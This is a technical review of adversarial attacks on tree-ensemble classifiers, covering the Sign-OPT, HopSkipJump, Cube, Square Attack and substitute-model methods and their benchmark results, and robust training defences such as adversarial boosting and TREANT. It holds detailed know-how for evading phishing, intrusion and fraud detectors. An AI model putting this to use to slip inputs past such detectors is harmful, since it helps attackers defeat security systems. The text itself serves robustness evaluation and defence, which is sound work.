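Every method that searches leaf combinations needs the trees' thresholds and leaf values. An attacker who can only submit inputs doesn't have these, and so doesn't know where the boxes are. Black-box attacks designed for neural networks still run on tree ensembles, because they only need a model that returns a label or a score, but many of them follow the boundary between the classes and rely on it being smooth.

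### Sign-OPT: searching over directions

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) attacks models that return only labels. It searches for the direction θ from the victim input that minimizes g(θ), the distance to the nearest adversarial point in that direction. The minimum of g is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

A binary search along the direction θ finds g(θ) but takes tens of queries. An earlier attack ran such a search for every direction it tried and needed about 20,000 queries per image. Sign-OPT only checks whether the boundary is closer in a slightly different direction θ + εu, where u is a random vector. This takes one query, for the point at distance g(θ) in the new direction. If the model puts this point in a different class from the victim's, the boundary is closer in the new direction. Otherwise it is at least as far away.

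One step repeats the check for 200 random vectors and combines the answers:

θ ← θ − η · (1/200) Σ s_q u_q

Here s_q is −1 if the boundary is closer in the direction θ + εu_q, and +1 otherwise. The attack uses more queries to choose the step size η and measure the new distance. On a neural network for MNIST, the average L2 distance was 1.54 after 4,000 queries and 1.09 after 14,000.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the slope of g shrinks as the attack proceeds, but their proof assumes that g is smooth, and in a tree ensemble g has sharp bends. The table lists the value of g for several directions from the victim input (1, 3) of the example ensemble.

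| Angle above the a-axis | Boundary point | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | (4.73, 4) | 3.86 |
| 27° | (3, 4) | 2.24 |
| 45° | (3, 5) | 2.83 |
| 60° | (2.15, 5) | 2.31 |
| 90° | (1, 5) | 2 |

A search that starts at 60° turns upwards and reaches the optimum at 90°. A search that starts at 30°, where the distance is also 2.31, turns downwards and stops at 27°. To get from there to the optimum, it would have to turn through 45°, where the distance is larger.

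In other ensembles, g can also jump. If a small change in direction makes the line miss the corner of an adversarial box, the next adversarial point along the new direction may be much farther away.

### HopSkipJump: estimating the boundary's orientation

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also use labels alone. Their attack starts from any adversarial example, such as the victim input mixed with enough random noise. Step t has three parts:

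1. A binary search along the line to the victim input finds a point just on the adversarial side of the boundary.
2. The attack submits 100√t points at a small distance from this one, in random directions. It averages these directions, counting adversarial ones as positive and the others as negative. On a flat boundary, the average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the adversarial region.
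3. The attack moves in this direction by the current distance to the victim input divided by √t. If the new point isn't adversarial, it halves the move until it is.

The next binary search approaches the victim input from a different direction. The second part uses most of the queries. It takes 100 in the first step and 632 in the fortieth, or about 17,000 over 40 steps.

The theory behind the attack assumes that the model's score is differentiable and has a non-zero gradient at the boundary. A tree ensemble meets neither condition. The gradient estimate can still work on a flat part of the ensemble's boundary, because the labels differ on the two sides.

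Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested a black-box attack on a random forest for MNIST. A preprocessing step compared each pixel, a value between 0 and 1, with a cutoff and set it to 0 or 1. With a cutoff of 0.1, about 96% of the attack's adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 from the original images after 1,000 queries. This is a loose limit, because it lets the attacker turn every black pixel white. Raising all 784 pixels from 0 to just above 0.1 is a change of length 2.8.

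The test with a cutoff of 0.5 is more informative, because a distance of 3 is then enough to flip only 36 fully black or white pixels. The median distance fell to 3 after 3,000 queries, and 99% of the images were within that distance after 25,000. An older attack that walks randomly along the boundary still had a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries.

### Corners in the boundary

The boundary of a tree ensemble is made of flat faces that meet at right angles, because each face lies at a threshold of one feature. In the example, the boundary runs along b = 5 until a = 3, drops to b = 4, and continues to the right.

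Suppose an attack under the L1 norm has reached (3, 4), at a distance of 3. The optimum is near (1, 5), at a distance of 2. The path along the boundary goes up to (3, 5), where the distance is 4, and then left to (1, 5). An attack that accepts only improvements never takes the first step.

The leaf-tuple attack gets stuck at the same point, the nearest corner of the tuple (1, 3, 7), so searching over leaves instead of points doesn't help here.

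In an example by Zhang and colleagues, an ensemble of three trees takes two features between 0 and 25. Under L1, a boundary-following attack gets stuck at a point *a*. To reach a nearer adversarial point, *b*, it would have to go around a corner at (5, 10), which is further from the victim input than *a* is. The leaf-tuple attack gets past *a* by changing one leaf at a time. It compares the distances of whole boxes, so the distance at the corner between them doesn't matter. Under L∞, however, the leaf-tuple attack also stops at *a*, according to Zhang and colleagues.

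Black-box attacks can sometimes get around a corner by taking long steps. Suppose HopSkipJump starts from (8, 4.5) in the example ensemble and estimates the boundary's orientation exactly. The first binary search ends at (5.67, 4), at an L2 distance of 4.77 from the original input. The boundary is horizontal there, so the attack raises b by 4.77. The next binary search ends at (2.62, 5), at a distance of 2.57. This point is on the same face as the optimum, and further steps move towards it. From the same start, the leaf-tuple attack stops at the tuple (1, 3, 7).

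This is harder with many features. The steps get shorter, and by the fortieth step each is at most about a sixth of the current distance. The boundary's orientation is also hard to estimate near a corner. If a point is adversarial only when k features have each passed a threshold, about one in 2^k random points near the corner is adversarial. For k = 10, a batch of 632 points will more often than not contain no adversarial point, so all the labels will be the same and give no information about the direction.

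### The Cube attack: jumping to the edge of the permitted range

Andriushchenko and Hein designed the Cube attack for boosted trees. It needs the model's score and a fixed L∞ radius ε. In each step, every feature has a 50% chance of changing, by +2ε or −2ε with equal probability. The attack then clips the feature to within ε of the victim's value. This range is 2ε wide, so a feature that changes always lands on one of its ends. The attack keeps the new input only if it lowers the margin, which is the score signed so that positive values mean a correct prediction.

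A step costs one query. Zhang and colleagues list 100 per iteration for the version they tested.

With a radius of 2.5 in the example, b can jump from 3 to 0.5 or 5.5. Each step has a 1/4 chance of raising b, which makes the score positive whatever happens to a. All other changes leave the score at −2 or lower it to −5, so the attack rejects them. The attack succeeds within ten steps with a probability of 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%. It doesn't move along the boundary, so the corner at (3, 5) doesn't block it.

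The attack can miss adversarial examples inside the permitted range. If another model changed its prediction only for b between 5 and 6, an attack with a radius of 4 would find nothing, because it could move b only to −1 or 7. Andriushchenko and Hein consider such cases unlikely when the radius is small. For many of their models, the error rate under the attack equalled a proven upper limit, so the attack had missed nothing.

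To estimate r*, the attacker has to repeat the attack with different radii. The results are also poorly suited to L1 and L2 because the attack changes many features at once. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.01, the L∞ distance is 0.01 but the L1 distance is 7.84.

### Starting from training data

According to Zhang and colleagues, the approximate version of the region-based attack by Yang and colleagues (2019) searches only the regions of the model that contain training examples of another class. In a tree ensemble, each region is the box of a leaf tuple. The attacker can clip the victim input to each box and keep the nearest result. The attack uses neither random changes nor boundary-following.

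This method requires the training data and the model's thresholds, so it isn't black-box, although comparisons often list it next to black-box attacks. The attacker needs the thresholds to know where a box ends. With labels alone, the attacker can tell that a training example is adversarial, but not how far its region extends towards the victim input.

This search, like the search over "live" regions from research on counterfactual explanations, can't get stuck, but it misses any adversarial region that contains no training example.

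### Tests on security models in 2026

Square Attack is a random search that works much like the Cube attack. It revealed the weakness of the phishing model on which ZOO had failed. Rajhans and Khawarey ran Square Attack and HopSkipJump on random forests and XGBoost models for four security datasets. The table gives their robustness index, which is the average accuracy over limits of 0 to 0.3 standard deviations on the change to each feature. A lower value means a stronger attack.

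| Dataset | Features | Model | Accuracy without attack | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 48 | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| | | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusions) | 43 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| | | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 10 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
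| | | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 83 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| | | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Square Attack was stronger in every row. It used 150 queries per input and limit, while HopSkipJump used 160 to estimate orientations and more for its binary searches. But Square Attack had access to scores, so the comparison doesn't show that random changes are better than boundary-following when both attacks have only labels.

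HopSkipJump also ran with far fewer queries than its designers intended. It took eight steps with 20 random directions each, whereas the original settings start at 100 directions and increase. On a perfectly flat boundary, 20 directions give an estimate that is typically about 40° off with 10 features and almost 70° off with 83, and an estimate 90° off would be useless. This fits the small gap between the two attacks on NF-ToN-IoT, which has only 10 features. But the number of features can't fully explain the gap, because it is even smaller for the random forest on the phishing data, which has 48.

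Neither type of ensemble was consistently more robust. Under Square Attack, the random forest did much better than XGBoost on the phishing data but worse on UNSW-NB15, where the forest's accuracy fell almost to zero at perturbation limits above 0.167.

Most of these values come from a single run, with 300 inputs for Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. But Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost with five random seeds, and the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, so that result is reliable. It is less clear how well it applies to real attackers. The phishing features have only two or three possible values, according to Rajhans and Khawarey, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations creates values that no real address has.

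### Attacking a substitute model

An attacker can also use queries to train a substitute that has a gradient. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did this with XGBoost and two pretrained models for tabular data, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. For each of the three, they trained a small neural network to reproduce the model's probabilities. They then ran 50 steps of a PGD-style attack on each network and submitted the resulting inputs to the original model.

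The tests used two datasets of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, with 2,000 training rows, 1,000 test rows and five repetitions. The control added random noise within the same limit for each feature. The difference between the success rates of the attack and the random noise measures how much the attack gains from choosing its direction.

On N-BaIoT, with a limit of 0.5 standard deviations, the attack changed XGBoost's prediction for 64.7% of the inputs that the model had classified correctly. Random noise changed 26.1%. The next table shows the largest gap between the attack and random noise for each model, in percentage points, and the limit at which it occurred.

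| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 38.5 at 0.3 | 52.0 at 0.1 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at 0.2 | 54.3 at 0.3 |
| TabICL | 35.1 at 0.05 | 51.4 at 0.5 |

An attacker can use the gradient of a smooth substitute model to guide an attack on a step function, even without access to the trees. XGBoost was about as vulnerable to this attack as the pretrained models.

Comparing the attack with noise matters most for TabICL. On CIC-IDS2017, the gap between their success rates shrank to 0.6 points at a limit of 0.5. The attack's high success rate alone would have made it look much more effective than it was.

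However, the control was somewhat too easy to beat. Nassiri and colleagues drew the noise for each feature uniformly from the permitted range, so the average change was half the limit, while the attack could change every feature by the full limit. Changing each feature by the full limit in a random direction would have been a stricter comparison.

The substitutes agreed with the original models on 98% to 99% of unchanged inputs. All three models classified these datasets almost perfectly, so this agreement is easy to achieve and is weak evidence that the boundaries match. The transfer of attacks from the substitutes to the original models is better evidence. Nassiri and colleagues allowed every feature to change independently, so the altered records may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

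Once the attacker has trained the substitute, they can prepare an attack on a new input without querying the original model, and they need only one query to check whether it works. But training the substitute this way requires the original model's output probabilities, and the resulting attacks are not tuned to that model's thresholds.

### When to use a black-box attack

Black-box attacks are the right choice when the trees are unavailable, for example when a company tests a model rented from a supplier. They also suit a model that is only part of a larger system. In the MNIST test with binary pixels, HopSkipJump submitted ordinary images and required no information about the preprocessing. A fraud detector might combine a random forest with a neural network and handwritten rules. A leaf-tuple search can't handle the neural network, but a black-box attack can treat the whole system as one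 function.

The number of queries can limit the attack in practice. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, the 17,000 queries for 40 steps of HopSkipJump would take more than nine minutes per victim input. The operator could also notice many nearly identical inputs. Or it could return "unknown" for uncertain cases, which would hide the boundary the attack needs to find.

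If the trees are available, white-box attacks usually find smaller changes than black-box attacks do. A black-box attack is still a useful check on them because it queries the deployed model directly. If it finds an adversarial example closer than the r* reported by an exact solver, the solver's version of the model must be wrong. For example, the solver may treat a threshold as "less than" where the deployed model uses "at most".

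## How the attacks compare in perturbation size and running time

Comparisons of these attacks usually refer to tests that Zhang and colleagues published with the leaf-tuple attack in 2020. For nine datasets, they attacked boosted trees that Chen and colleagues had trained with XGBoost for their work on verification, and random forests that they trained themselves. All features ran from 0 to 1, and every attack could use 20 threads. The averages for boosted trees usually cover 500 test inputs, but only 50 where a method was very slow, mostly the exact solver on large models. Zhang and colleagues compared running times instead of the number of queries, the usual measure for black-box attacks, because a white-box attack doesn't work through queries.

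Later tests extended this benchmark. Pigmans measured how much the leaf-tuple attack depends on its starting points, and Rajhans and Khawarey ran black-box attacks on models for security data. Cascioli and colleagues timed the leaf-tuple attack against VERITAS on smaller models, and their results alter the earlier conclusions about its speed.

### Results on boosted trees

The table gives the average distance and the time per input for three of the nine datasets. "Regions" stands for the search through regions that contain training examples.

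| Dataset and norm | Exact solver | Leaf-tuple attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.014 in 375 s | 0.029 in 0.237 s | 0.056 in 4.42 s | 0.117 in 28.7 s | 0.195 in 3.70 s | 0.983 in 4.11 s |
| Covtype, L∞ | 0.028 in 10 min | 0.032 in 0.038 s | 0.036 in 0.958 s | 0.074 in 0.209 s | 0.047 in 0.508 s | 0.086 in 3.05 s |
| HIGGS, L∞ | 0.004 in 52 min | 0.004 in 0.036 s | 0.005 in 0.862 s | 0.012 in 0.157 s | 0.009 in 0.465 s | 0.099 in 55.3 s |
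| MNIST, L2 | 0.043 in 32.5 s | 0.072 in 0.243 s | 0.310 in 6.67 s | 1.45 in 23.7 s | 1.20 in 8.71 s | 5.38 in 4.11 s |
| Covtype, L2 | 0.042 in 237 s | 0.045 in 0.039 s | 0.070 in 1.06 s | 0.123 in 0.217 s | 0.061 in 0.976 s | 0.129 in 3.03 s |
| HIGGS, L2 | 0.007 in 13 min | 0.008 in 0.037 s | 0.013 in 0.905 s | 0.015 in 0.154 s | 0.015 in 1.02 s | 0.196 in 55.5 s |

HopSkipJump's running time on MNIST fluctuated. Zhang and colleagues also give a figure of 1.8 seconds for the L∞ attack.

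The leaf-tuple attack found the smallest average perturbation of the five approximate attacks on all nine datasets, under both norms. On MNIST under L∞, its average of 0.029 changes each pixel by up to about 7 of 255 grey levels, while the exact minimum averages about 4 grey levels. Relying on HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT would make this model seem 8 or 14 times as robust as it is.

Cube was the closest competitor on the larger models under L∞, but it was unreliable. On the breast-cancer model its average perturbation was 0.530, more than twice the exact value of 0.222 and the worst of all the attacks. Its L2 results are not a fair test, because Zhang and colleagues measured the L2 size of the perturbations it had found under L∞.

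The black-box attacks were much further from the optimum on images than on data with few features. Under L1, Sign-OPT's average perturbation on MNIST was 22.8, or 110 times the exact average of 0.207. The search through training regions was also much further from the optimum on images. On the breast-cancer model it took less than a millisecond and found smaller perturbations than both HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, but on MNIST it changed at least one pixel by almost the full range. It was also slow on HIGGS because it had to search 10.5 million training examples.

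### How much faster than the exact solver?

Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as "thousands of times faster" than the exact solver on most of the large ensembles, though the speedup depends on the norm and the type of model. The next table summarises the speedups across the nine datasets.

| Models and norm | Lowest | Median | Highest | Datasets above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, L∞ | 13 | 943 | 87,167 | 4 |
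| Boosted trees, L2 | 11 | 123 | 20,622 | 2 |
| Boosted trees, L1 | 6 | 147 | 30,184 | 2 |
| Random forests, L∞ | 8 | 114 | 1,951 | 2 |
| Random forests, L2 | 1.6 | 62 | 753 | 0 |

The leaf-tuple attack's speedup over the solver is largest on HIGGS under L∞. On MNIST under L2, the attack is only 134 times faster. The speedup is smallest for the random forest that distinguishes 2s from 6s, where the attack took 0.045 seconds and the solver took 0.071.

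Almost all of this variation comes from the solver. The leaf-tuple attack took less than half a second per input on every boosted model, while the solver took from about 0.01 seconds to 52 minutes. The norm also affects the solver's running time far more. Switching from L2 to L∞ on MNIST raised it from 32.5 to 375 seconds, but left the leaf-tuple attack's time almost unchanged. This is probably because L∞ measures only the largest change. Once one pixel has moved by 0.01, every other pixel can move by up to 0.01 without increasing the L∞ distance, so the solver has many more combinations to rule out.

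On small models, the speedup can disappear. Cascioli and colleagues attacked boosted models with 50 trees of depth 4 to 6. The table gives the time in minutes for 10,000 victims.

| Dataset | Exact solver | Leaf-tuple attack | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.9 | 48 | 0.8 |
| Prostate | 12.8 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| Road safety | 10.7 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Sensorless | 29.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 |

On MNIST, the exact solver was twice as fast as the leaf-tuple attack, and on the other three datasets it was at most about four times slower. The MNIST model that Zhang and colleagues attacked was much larger, with 400 trees of depth 8 for each pair of classes. Cascioli and colleagues also used different hardware, a four-core processor, which may have slowed the leaf-tuple attack more than the solver because the attack repeats its search from 20 starting points.

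VERITAS was 25 to 60 times faster than the leaf-tuple attack and had the same success rate, but its task was easier because it only had to find an adversarial example within a fixed L∞ distance. For MNIST, that distance was 0.3, about ten times the average that the leaf-tuple attack reached on the larger MNIST model. With a limit this large, two attacks can have equal success rates even if one finds much smaller perturbations.

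A speedup over an exact solver also depends on which solver is used. Zhang and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial program, while *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* solves the same mixed-integer program with the open-source SCIP, so their running times are not directly comparable.

### Why the gap to the optimum varies

The leaf-tuple attack's average distance ranged from almost exactly the optimum to 2.15 times the optimum on boosted trees. The gap was larger on datasets with more features:

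- On the five datasets with at most 54 features, the average was at most 14% above the exact one under L∞ and L2.
- On web spam, with 254 features, it was 25% above under L∞.
- On the three image models, with 784 features, it was 49% to 115% above under L∞ and 34% to 67% above under L2.

With many features, getting closer to the original input often requires several changes at once. Under L∞, the attack has to reduce the largest change, and on an image many pixels may have changed by nearly that amount. Moving one pixel back can lower the score too much unless another pixel moves further away to compensate, and the greedy search often can't make both changes together.

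On HIGGS, the gap was small even though the search typically ended many leaves away from the optimum. The model has up to 76,500 tests on 28 features, or about 2,700 per feature, so neighbouring thresholds are often very close together and crossing one hardly changes the distance.

Some of the ratios are also less precise than they look. On HIGGS under L∞, both averages round to 0.004, so they could differ by more than 20% despite the reported ratio of 1.00. On MNIST under L∞, the ratio of 2.07 compares an average over 500 inputs for the leaf-tuple attack with an average over 50 for the solver. If the solver's average were 0.011, as Chen and colleagues found with 50 inputs on the same model, the ratio would be 2.6. The L2 ratio of 1.67 on MNIST is more reliable because both averages cover 500 inputs.

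### Random forests

Zhang and colleagues found that the leaf-tuple attack's average perturbation over 100 inputs was nearly optimal on random forests. Under L2, it was within 7% of the optimal average on all nine datasets and matched it to three decimals on six. Under L∞, the gap was at most 17%.

The exact solver was faster on random forests than on boosted trees for every dataset and both norms. For HIGGS under L∞, it took 21 seconds on the forest and 52 minutes on the boosted model, even though both had 300 trees of depth 8.

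Cascioli and colleagues concluded the opposite, that forests are harder to attack. The next table gives their times for the exact solver on 10,000 victims, with a cut-off at six hours. "Limit" is the largest change they allowed to any feature. The last column comes from their February 2024 preprint.

| Dataset | Depth of boosted trees | Limit, boosted | Limit, forest | Time, boosted | Time, forest | Time, forest (preprint) |
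|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 min | 26 min | 5.6 h |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 h | 56 min | 4.8 h |
| HIGGS | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3.3 h | 5.1 h | over 6 h |
| MiniBooNE | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | over 6 h | over 6 h | over 6 h |
| MNIST | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 24 min | 37 min | 2.7 h |
| Prostate | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 13 min | over 6 h | over 6 h |
| Road safety | 6 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 11 min | 45 min | 5.8 h |
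| Sensorless | 6 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 30 min | 53 min | over 6 h |
| Vehicle | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.5 h | 3.8 h | over 6 h |
| Web spam | 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 24 min | 1.5 h | over 6 h |

In the preprint, attacking the random forest on covtype took 44 times as long as attacking the boosted model. In the published version, it took 2.6 times as long. Both versions list the same tree depths and limits, so these settings don't explain the change.

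Even the published times are not directly comparable, because the forests could be much larger than the boosted models. The forests had trees of depth 10, with up to 1,024 leaves each, while a boosted tree of depth 6 has at most 64. Cascioli and colleagues had to cut the forests from 50 trees to 25 to run the exact solver, but these smaller forests could still have up to eight times as many leaves as most of the boosted models. For the prostate data, where the boosted trees had depth 4, the forest could have 32 times as many leaves, and this dataset also had by far the largest slowdown.

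The forest also had a larger limit on five datasets, and on those the solver took between 1.8 and more than 28 times as long on the forest. On four of the five datasets with equal limits, it took 0.6 to 1.5 times as long. On the fifth, MiniBooNE, both runs reached the cut-off, with the forest run further from finishing. More branches can be reached under a larger limit, which probably explains part of the difference.

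The two sets of results are compatible because forests were easier for the solver at equal size, but they usually need deeper trees, which make them harder. Equal-sized forests may be easier because their trees all learn to predict the same target, so crossing a threshold tends to push many of them in the same direction. Boosted trees correct each other's errors, so one change can raise some outputs and lower others. That would create more trade-offs for the solver to check and for a greedy search to miss, but these tests don't isolate this effect.

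The forests that Zhang and colleagues trained were also weak classifiers. The researchers used XGBoost's forest mode, with 80% of the training data for each tree and a maximum depth of 8 or less. Their forest for the digits 2 and 6, with trees of depth 4, misclassified 3.7% of the test images. Kantchelian and colleagues' forest for the same task, with trees up to 22 levels deep, misclassified 0.2%. The leaf-tuple attack's near-perfect results may not hold for forests that deep.

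The leaf-tuple attack can also rank two models incorrectly because the gap depends on the type of model. For the digits 2 and 6 under L2, its average distance was 0.245 on the boosted model and 0.207 on the forest, which makes the boosted model look more robust. The exact averages were 0.183 and 0.194, which make the forest look slightly more robust. The exact difference is small and the samples differ in size, but the attack's error was clearly larger than that difference.

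### Was the comparison fair?

One reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues objected that the leaf-tuple attack runs as compiled C++ code, while some competing attacks are written in Python, which is usually much slower.

Zhang and colleagues replied that the Python attacks spend most of their time running the model, which XGBoost does in compiled code. On Fashion-MNIST, these calls took 57% of HopSkipJump's time, 73% of Sign-OPT's and 73% of Cube's. If a rewrite eliminated all the remaining time, these percentages imply L∞ times of about 1.0 seconds per input for HopSkipJump, 3.2 for Sign-OPT and 4.0 for Cube, compared with 0.37 for the leaf-tuple attack. The programming language therefore can't explain the whole difference on this dataset. Running a tiny model, such as the four-tree one for breast cancer, takes much less time, so Python probably accounts for more of the difference there.

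Another reviewer thought the samples were too small. In response, Zhang and colleagues tested up to 5,000 inputs, but only on models trained to resist attacks. Most averages on the larger datasets hardly changed, although the leaf-tuple attack's average L∞ perturbation on ijcnn fell from 0.038 to 0.025. The objection therefore had some merit, and it applies even more to the exact averages, which came from 50 inputs.

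In the main comparison, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump each started from one adversarial example, while Cube and the leaf-tuple attack each started from 20. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of starts for all four attacks on four datasets, the leaf-tuple attack could still be orders of magnitude faster, so the unequal starts do not explain its lead.

A reviewer also objected that the leaf-tuple attack needs white-box access. This isn't a drawback for an evaluator who owns the model. The results show how much an attack can gain by using the trees' structure, but they don't show that the black-box attacks are badly designed.

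### Choosing an attack

An evaluator who needs an exact r* should first time the solver on a few inputs. Exact solving took about 0.14 seconds per input on Cascioli and colleagues' MNIST model, so there was little reason to approximate. It can take minutes or hours per input on large boosted models, and in those cases the leaf-tuple attack is a good way to get an upper bound. On images this bound may be twice the true distance, so it helps to also run the exact solver on a sample or compute a lower bound.

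VERITAS is a better choice for checking whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed L∞ distance, or for generating thousands of examples for training. If the trees are unavailable but the model returns scores, Cube is a reasonable choice under L∞. If the model returns only labels, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT can still show that it is fragile, but a large perturbation found by either attack is weak evidence that the model is robust.

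These distances are useful only if they reflect what an attacker can do. One reviewer asked how much an attacker cares about the size of a change unless it affects the cost of the attack. For a fraud or malware detector, a mixed-integer program with realistic costs and rules may therefore be worth its longer running time, even if another attack finds a smaller L2 distance in a fraction of a second.

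## Attacking hardened ensembles and limiting what the attacker may change

Ordinary training fits a tree ensemble to classify unchanged inputs correctly, without accounting for how close those inputs lie to the split thresholds. Hardening changes the training so that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to cause a misclassification. The two main approaches are adding adversarial examples to the training data and choosing each split by its worst-case result when inputs are perturbed.

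### Adding adversarial examples

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the first approach, which they call adversarial boosting, on telling 2s from 6s. Before adding each tree, they attack the current ensemble with symbolic prediction, their fast search over single-feature changes. For each of the 11,876 training images, the attack changes up to 28 of the 784 pixels to make the correct class as unlikely as possible. Changing 28 pixels is not enough to make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. The next tree then trains on the original images and the altered ones, all with their correct labels. Each round replaces the previous altered images, so the training set never exceeds 24,000 images, but over 1,000 rounds the model trains on more than 11 million altered images.

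The trees had to be deeper, with six levels instead of four, to keep the error rate acceptable. The hardened model misclassified 0.20% of the test images, compared with 0.25% for the standard one. It was harder to evade than any other model in the comparison under L0, but easier to evade than the standard boosted trees under L1, L2 and L∞.

The losses in robustness are more certain than the L0 gain. For the hardened model, the exact solver was still running after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it an hour per problem and used the best adversarial example it had found. The hardened model's distances are therefore upper bounds, while the standard model's are exact. If the upper bound is below the standard model's distance, the hardened model must be less robust. The L0 gain could be smaller than measured, because the solver may have missed closer examples.

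One likely reason for the losses is that the altered images had only a few pixels changed, by any amount, so training on them did little to prepare the model for small changes to many pixels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, point out that boosting never revises a tree after adding it, so later adversarial examples cannot correct the early trees, which remain a weak point. This could explain why robustness failed to improve, but not why it fell.

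In 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey avoided this problem by attacking a finished ensemble with Square Attack, adding altered examples equal to 25% of the training set, and retraining the whole model. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the robustness index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The index for the random forest on UNSW-NB15 rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but at the largest perturbation limit the model still classified only 7% of inputs correctly. For the random forest on the phishing data, the index fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarey suspect that the added examples were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust.

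Square Attack examples were used both to retrain the models and to measure these gains, so part of the improvement may be specific to that attack. On UNSW-NB15, the retrained XGBoost model also improved against HopSkipJump, by 0.081, so at least some of the gain carried over to a different attack.

### Choosing splits for their worst case

A tree-building algorithm normally tries many features and thresholds and keeps the split that most improves the fit. Chen and colleagues instead judge each split as if an attacker had moved the training points by up to ε in each feature, in the most harmful way. Only points within ε of the threshold can cross it. In their ten-point example, the best ordinary split classifies 80% of the points correctly, but every point is close enough to cross, so the accuracy under attack is zero. A split on the other feature gets 70% right with or without an attack.

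If m points lie near the threshold, the attacker can distribute them between the two sides in 2^m ways. Checking them all for every possible split would take too long, so for boosted trees Chen and colleagues check only four cases: the points all stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, argue that these four cases can miss the most harmful one. Their method chooses the leaf values that directly minimise the worst-case loss. In their example, the split tests whether feature p is at most 1, the attacker can change p by up to 1, and the loss is the sum of squared errors.

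| Training points | Target values | Leaf reached |
|---|---|---|
| two | −2 and −1 | always left |
| one, near the threshold | 0 | left, unless the attacker pushes it right |
| four | 2 each | always right |

Ordinary training gives each leaf the average of its points, which is −1 on the left and 2 on the right. The loss is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the attacker pushes the middle point to the right, its squared error rises from 1 to 4 and the total becomes 5.

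TREANT counts the middle point as belonging to the right leaf, because its loss is highest there. The leaf values become −1.5 and 1.6, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.56 + 4 × 0.16 = 3.7, but the loss without an attack rises from 2 to 3.39.

The next split can undo part of this protection. Suppose it divides the right leaf using a feature that the attacker can't change, and groups the middle point with one of the 2s. Their average is 1, and the other three points get a leaf with the value 2. The attacker now does better by leaving the middle point on the left, where its squared error is 2.25 instead of 1. The extra split therefore raises the worst-case loss slightly, to 3.75.

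TREANT prevents this by requiring the new leaf's error on the middle point to be at least 2.25. The leaf gets the value 1.5 instead of 1, the attacker gains nothing by changing plans, and the worst-case loss falls to 3.

Calzavara and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. The table gives the area under the ROC curve against the strongest attacker, which was also the attacker assumed during training. This area is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

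| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Four-case splitting | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Calzavara and colleagues wrote the attacker's rules, many of which let a feature change in only one direction. Four-case splitting was designed for equal changes in both directions, so the comparison may favour TREANT.

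*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, by a different group, assigns the points near a threshold one at a time, each to the side that makes the split worse. On average, this found a more harmful assignment than the four cases did in 93% of tests. Compared with four-case splitting, it raised the average minimal L∞ perturbation by a factor of 1.25 for boosted trees and 1.7 for random forests.

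### What robust training costs

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared several of these methods in 2025, allowing each method one processor core and up to 48 hours per dataset. The table gives median results for Ionosphere, a small radar dataset, and for a sample of 10,000 records from a fraud dataset. "Attacked" is the share of inputs that the model still classified correctly under the worst change within a fixed L∞ limit.

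| Method | Ionosphere: accuracy | Attacked | Training time | Fraud: accuracy | Attacked | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.15 s | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.19 s | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees, four-case splitting | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.29 s | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| Groot random forest | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.53 s | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
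| Provably robust boosting | 0.92 | 0.90 | 36 s | 0.78 | 0.78 | 47 min |
| TREANT random forest | 0.91 | 0.88 | 48 min | – | – | out of time |

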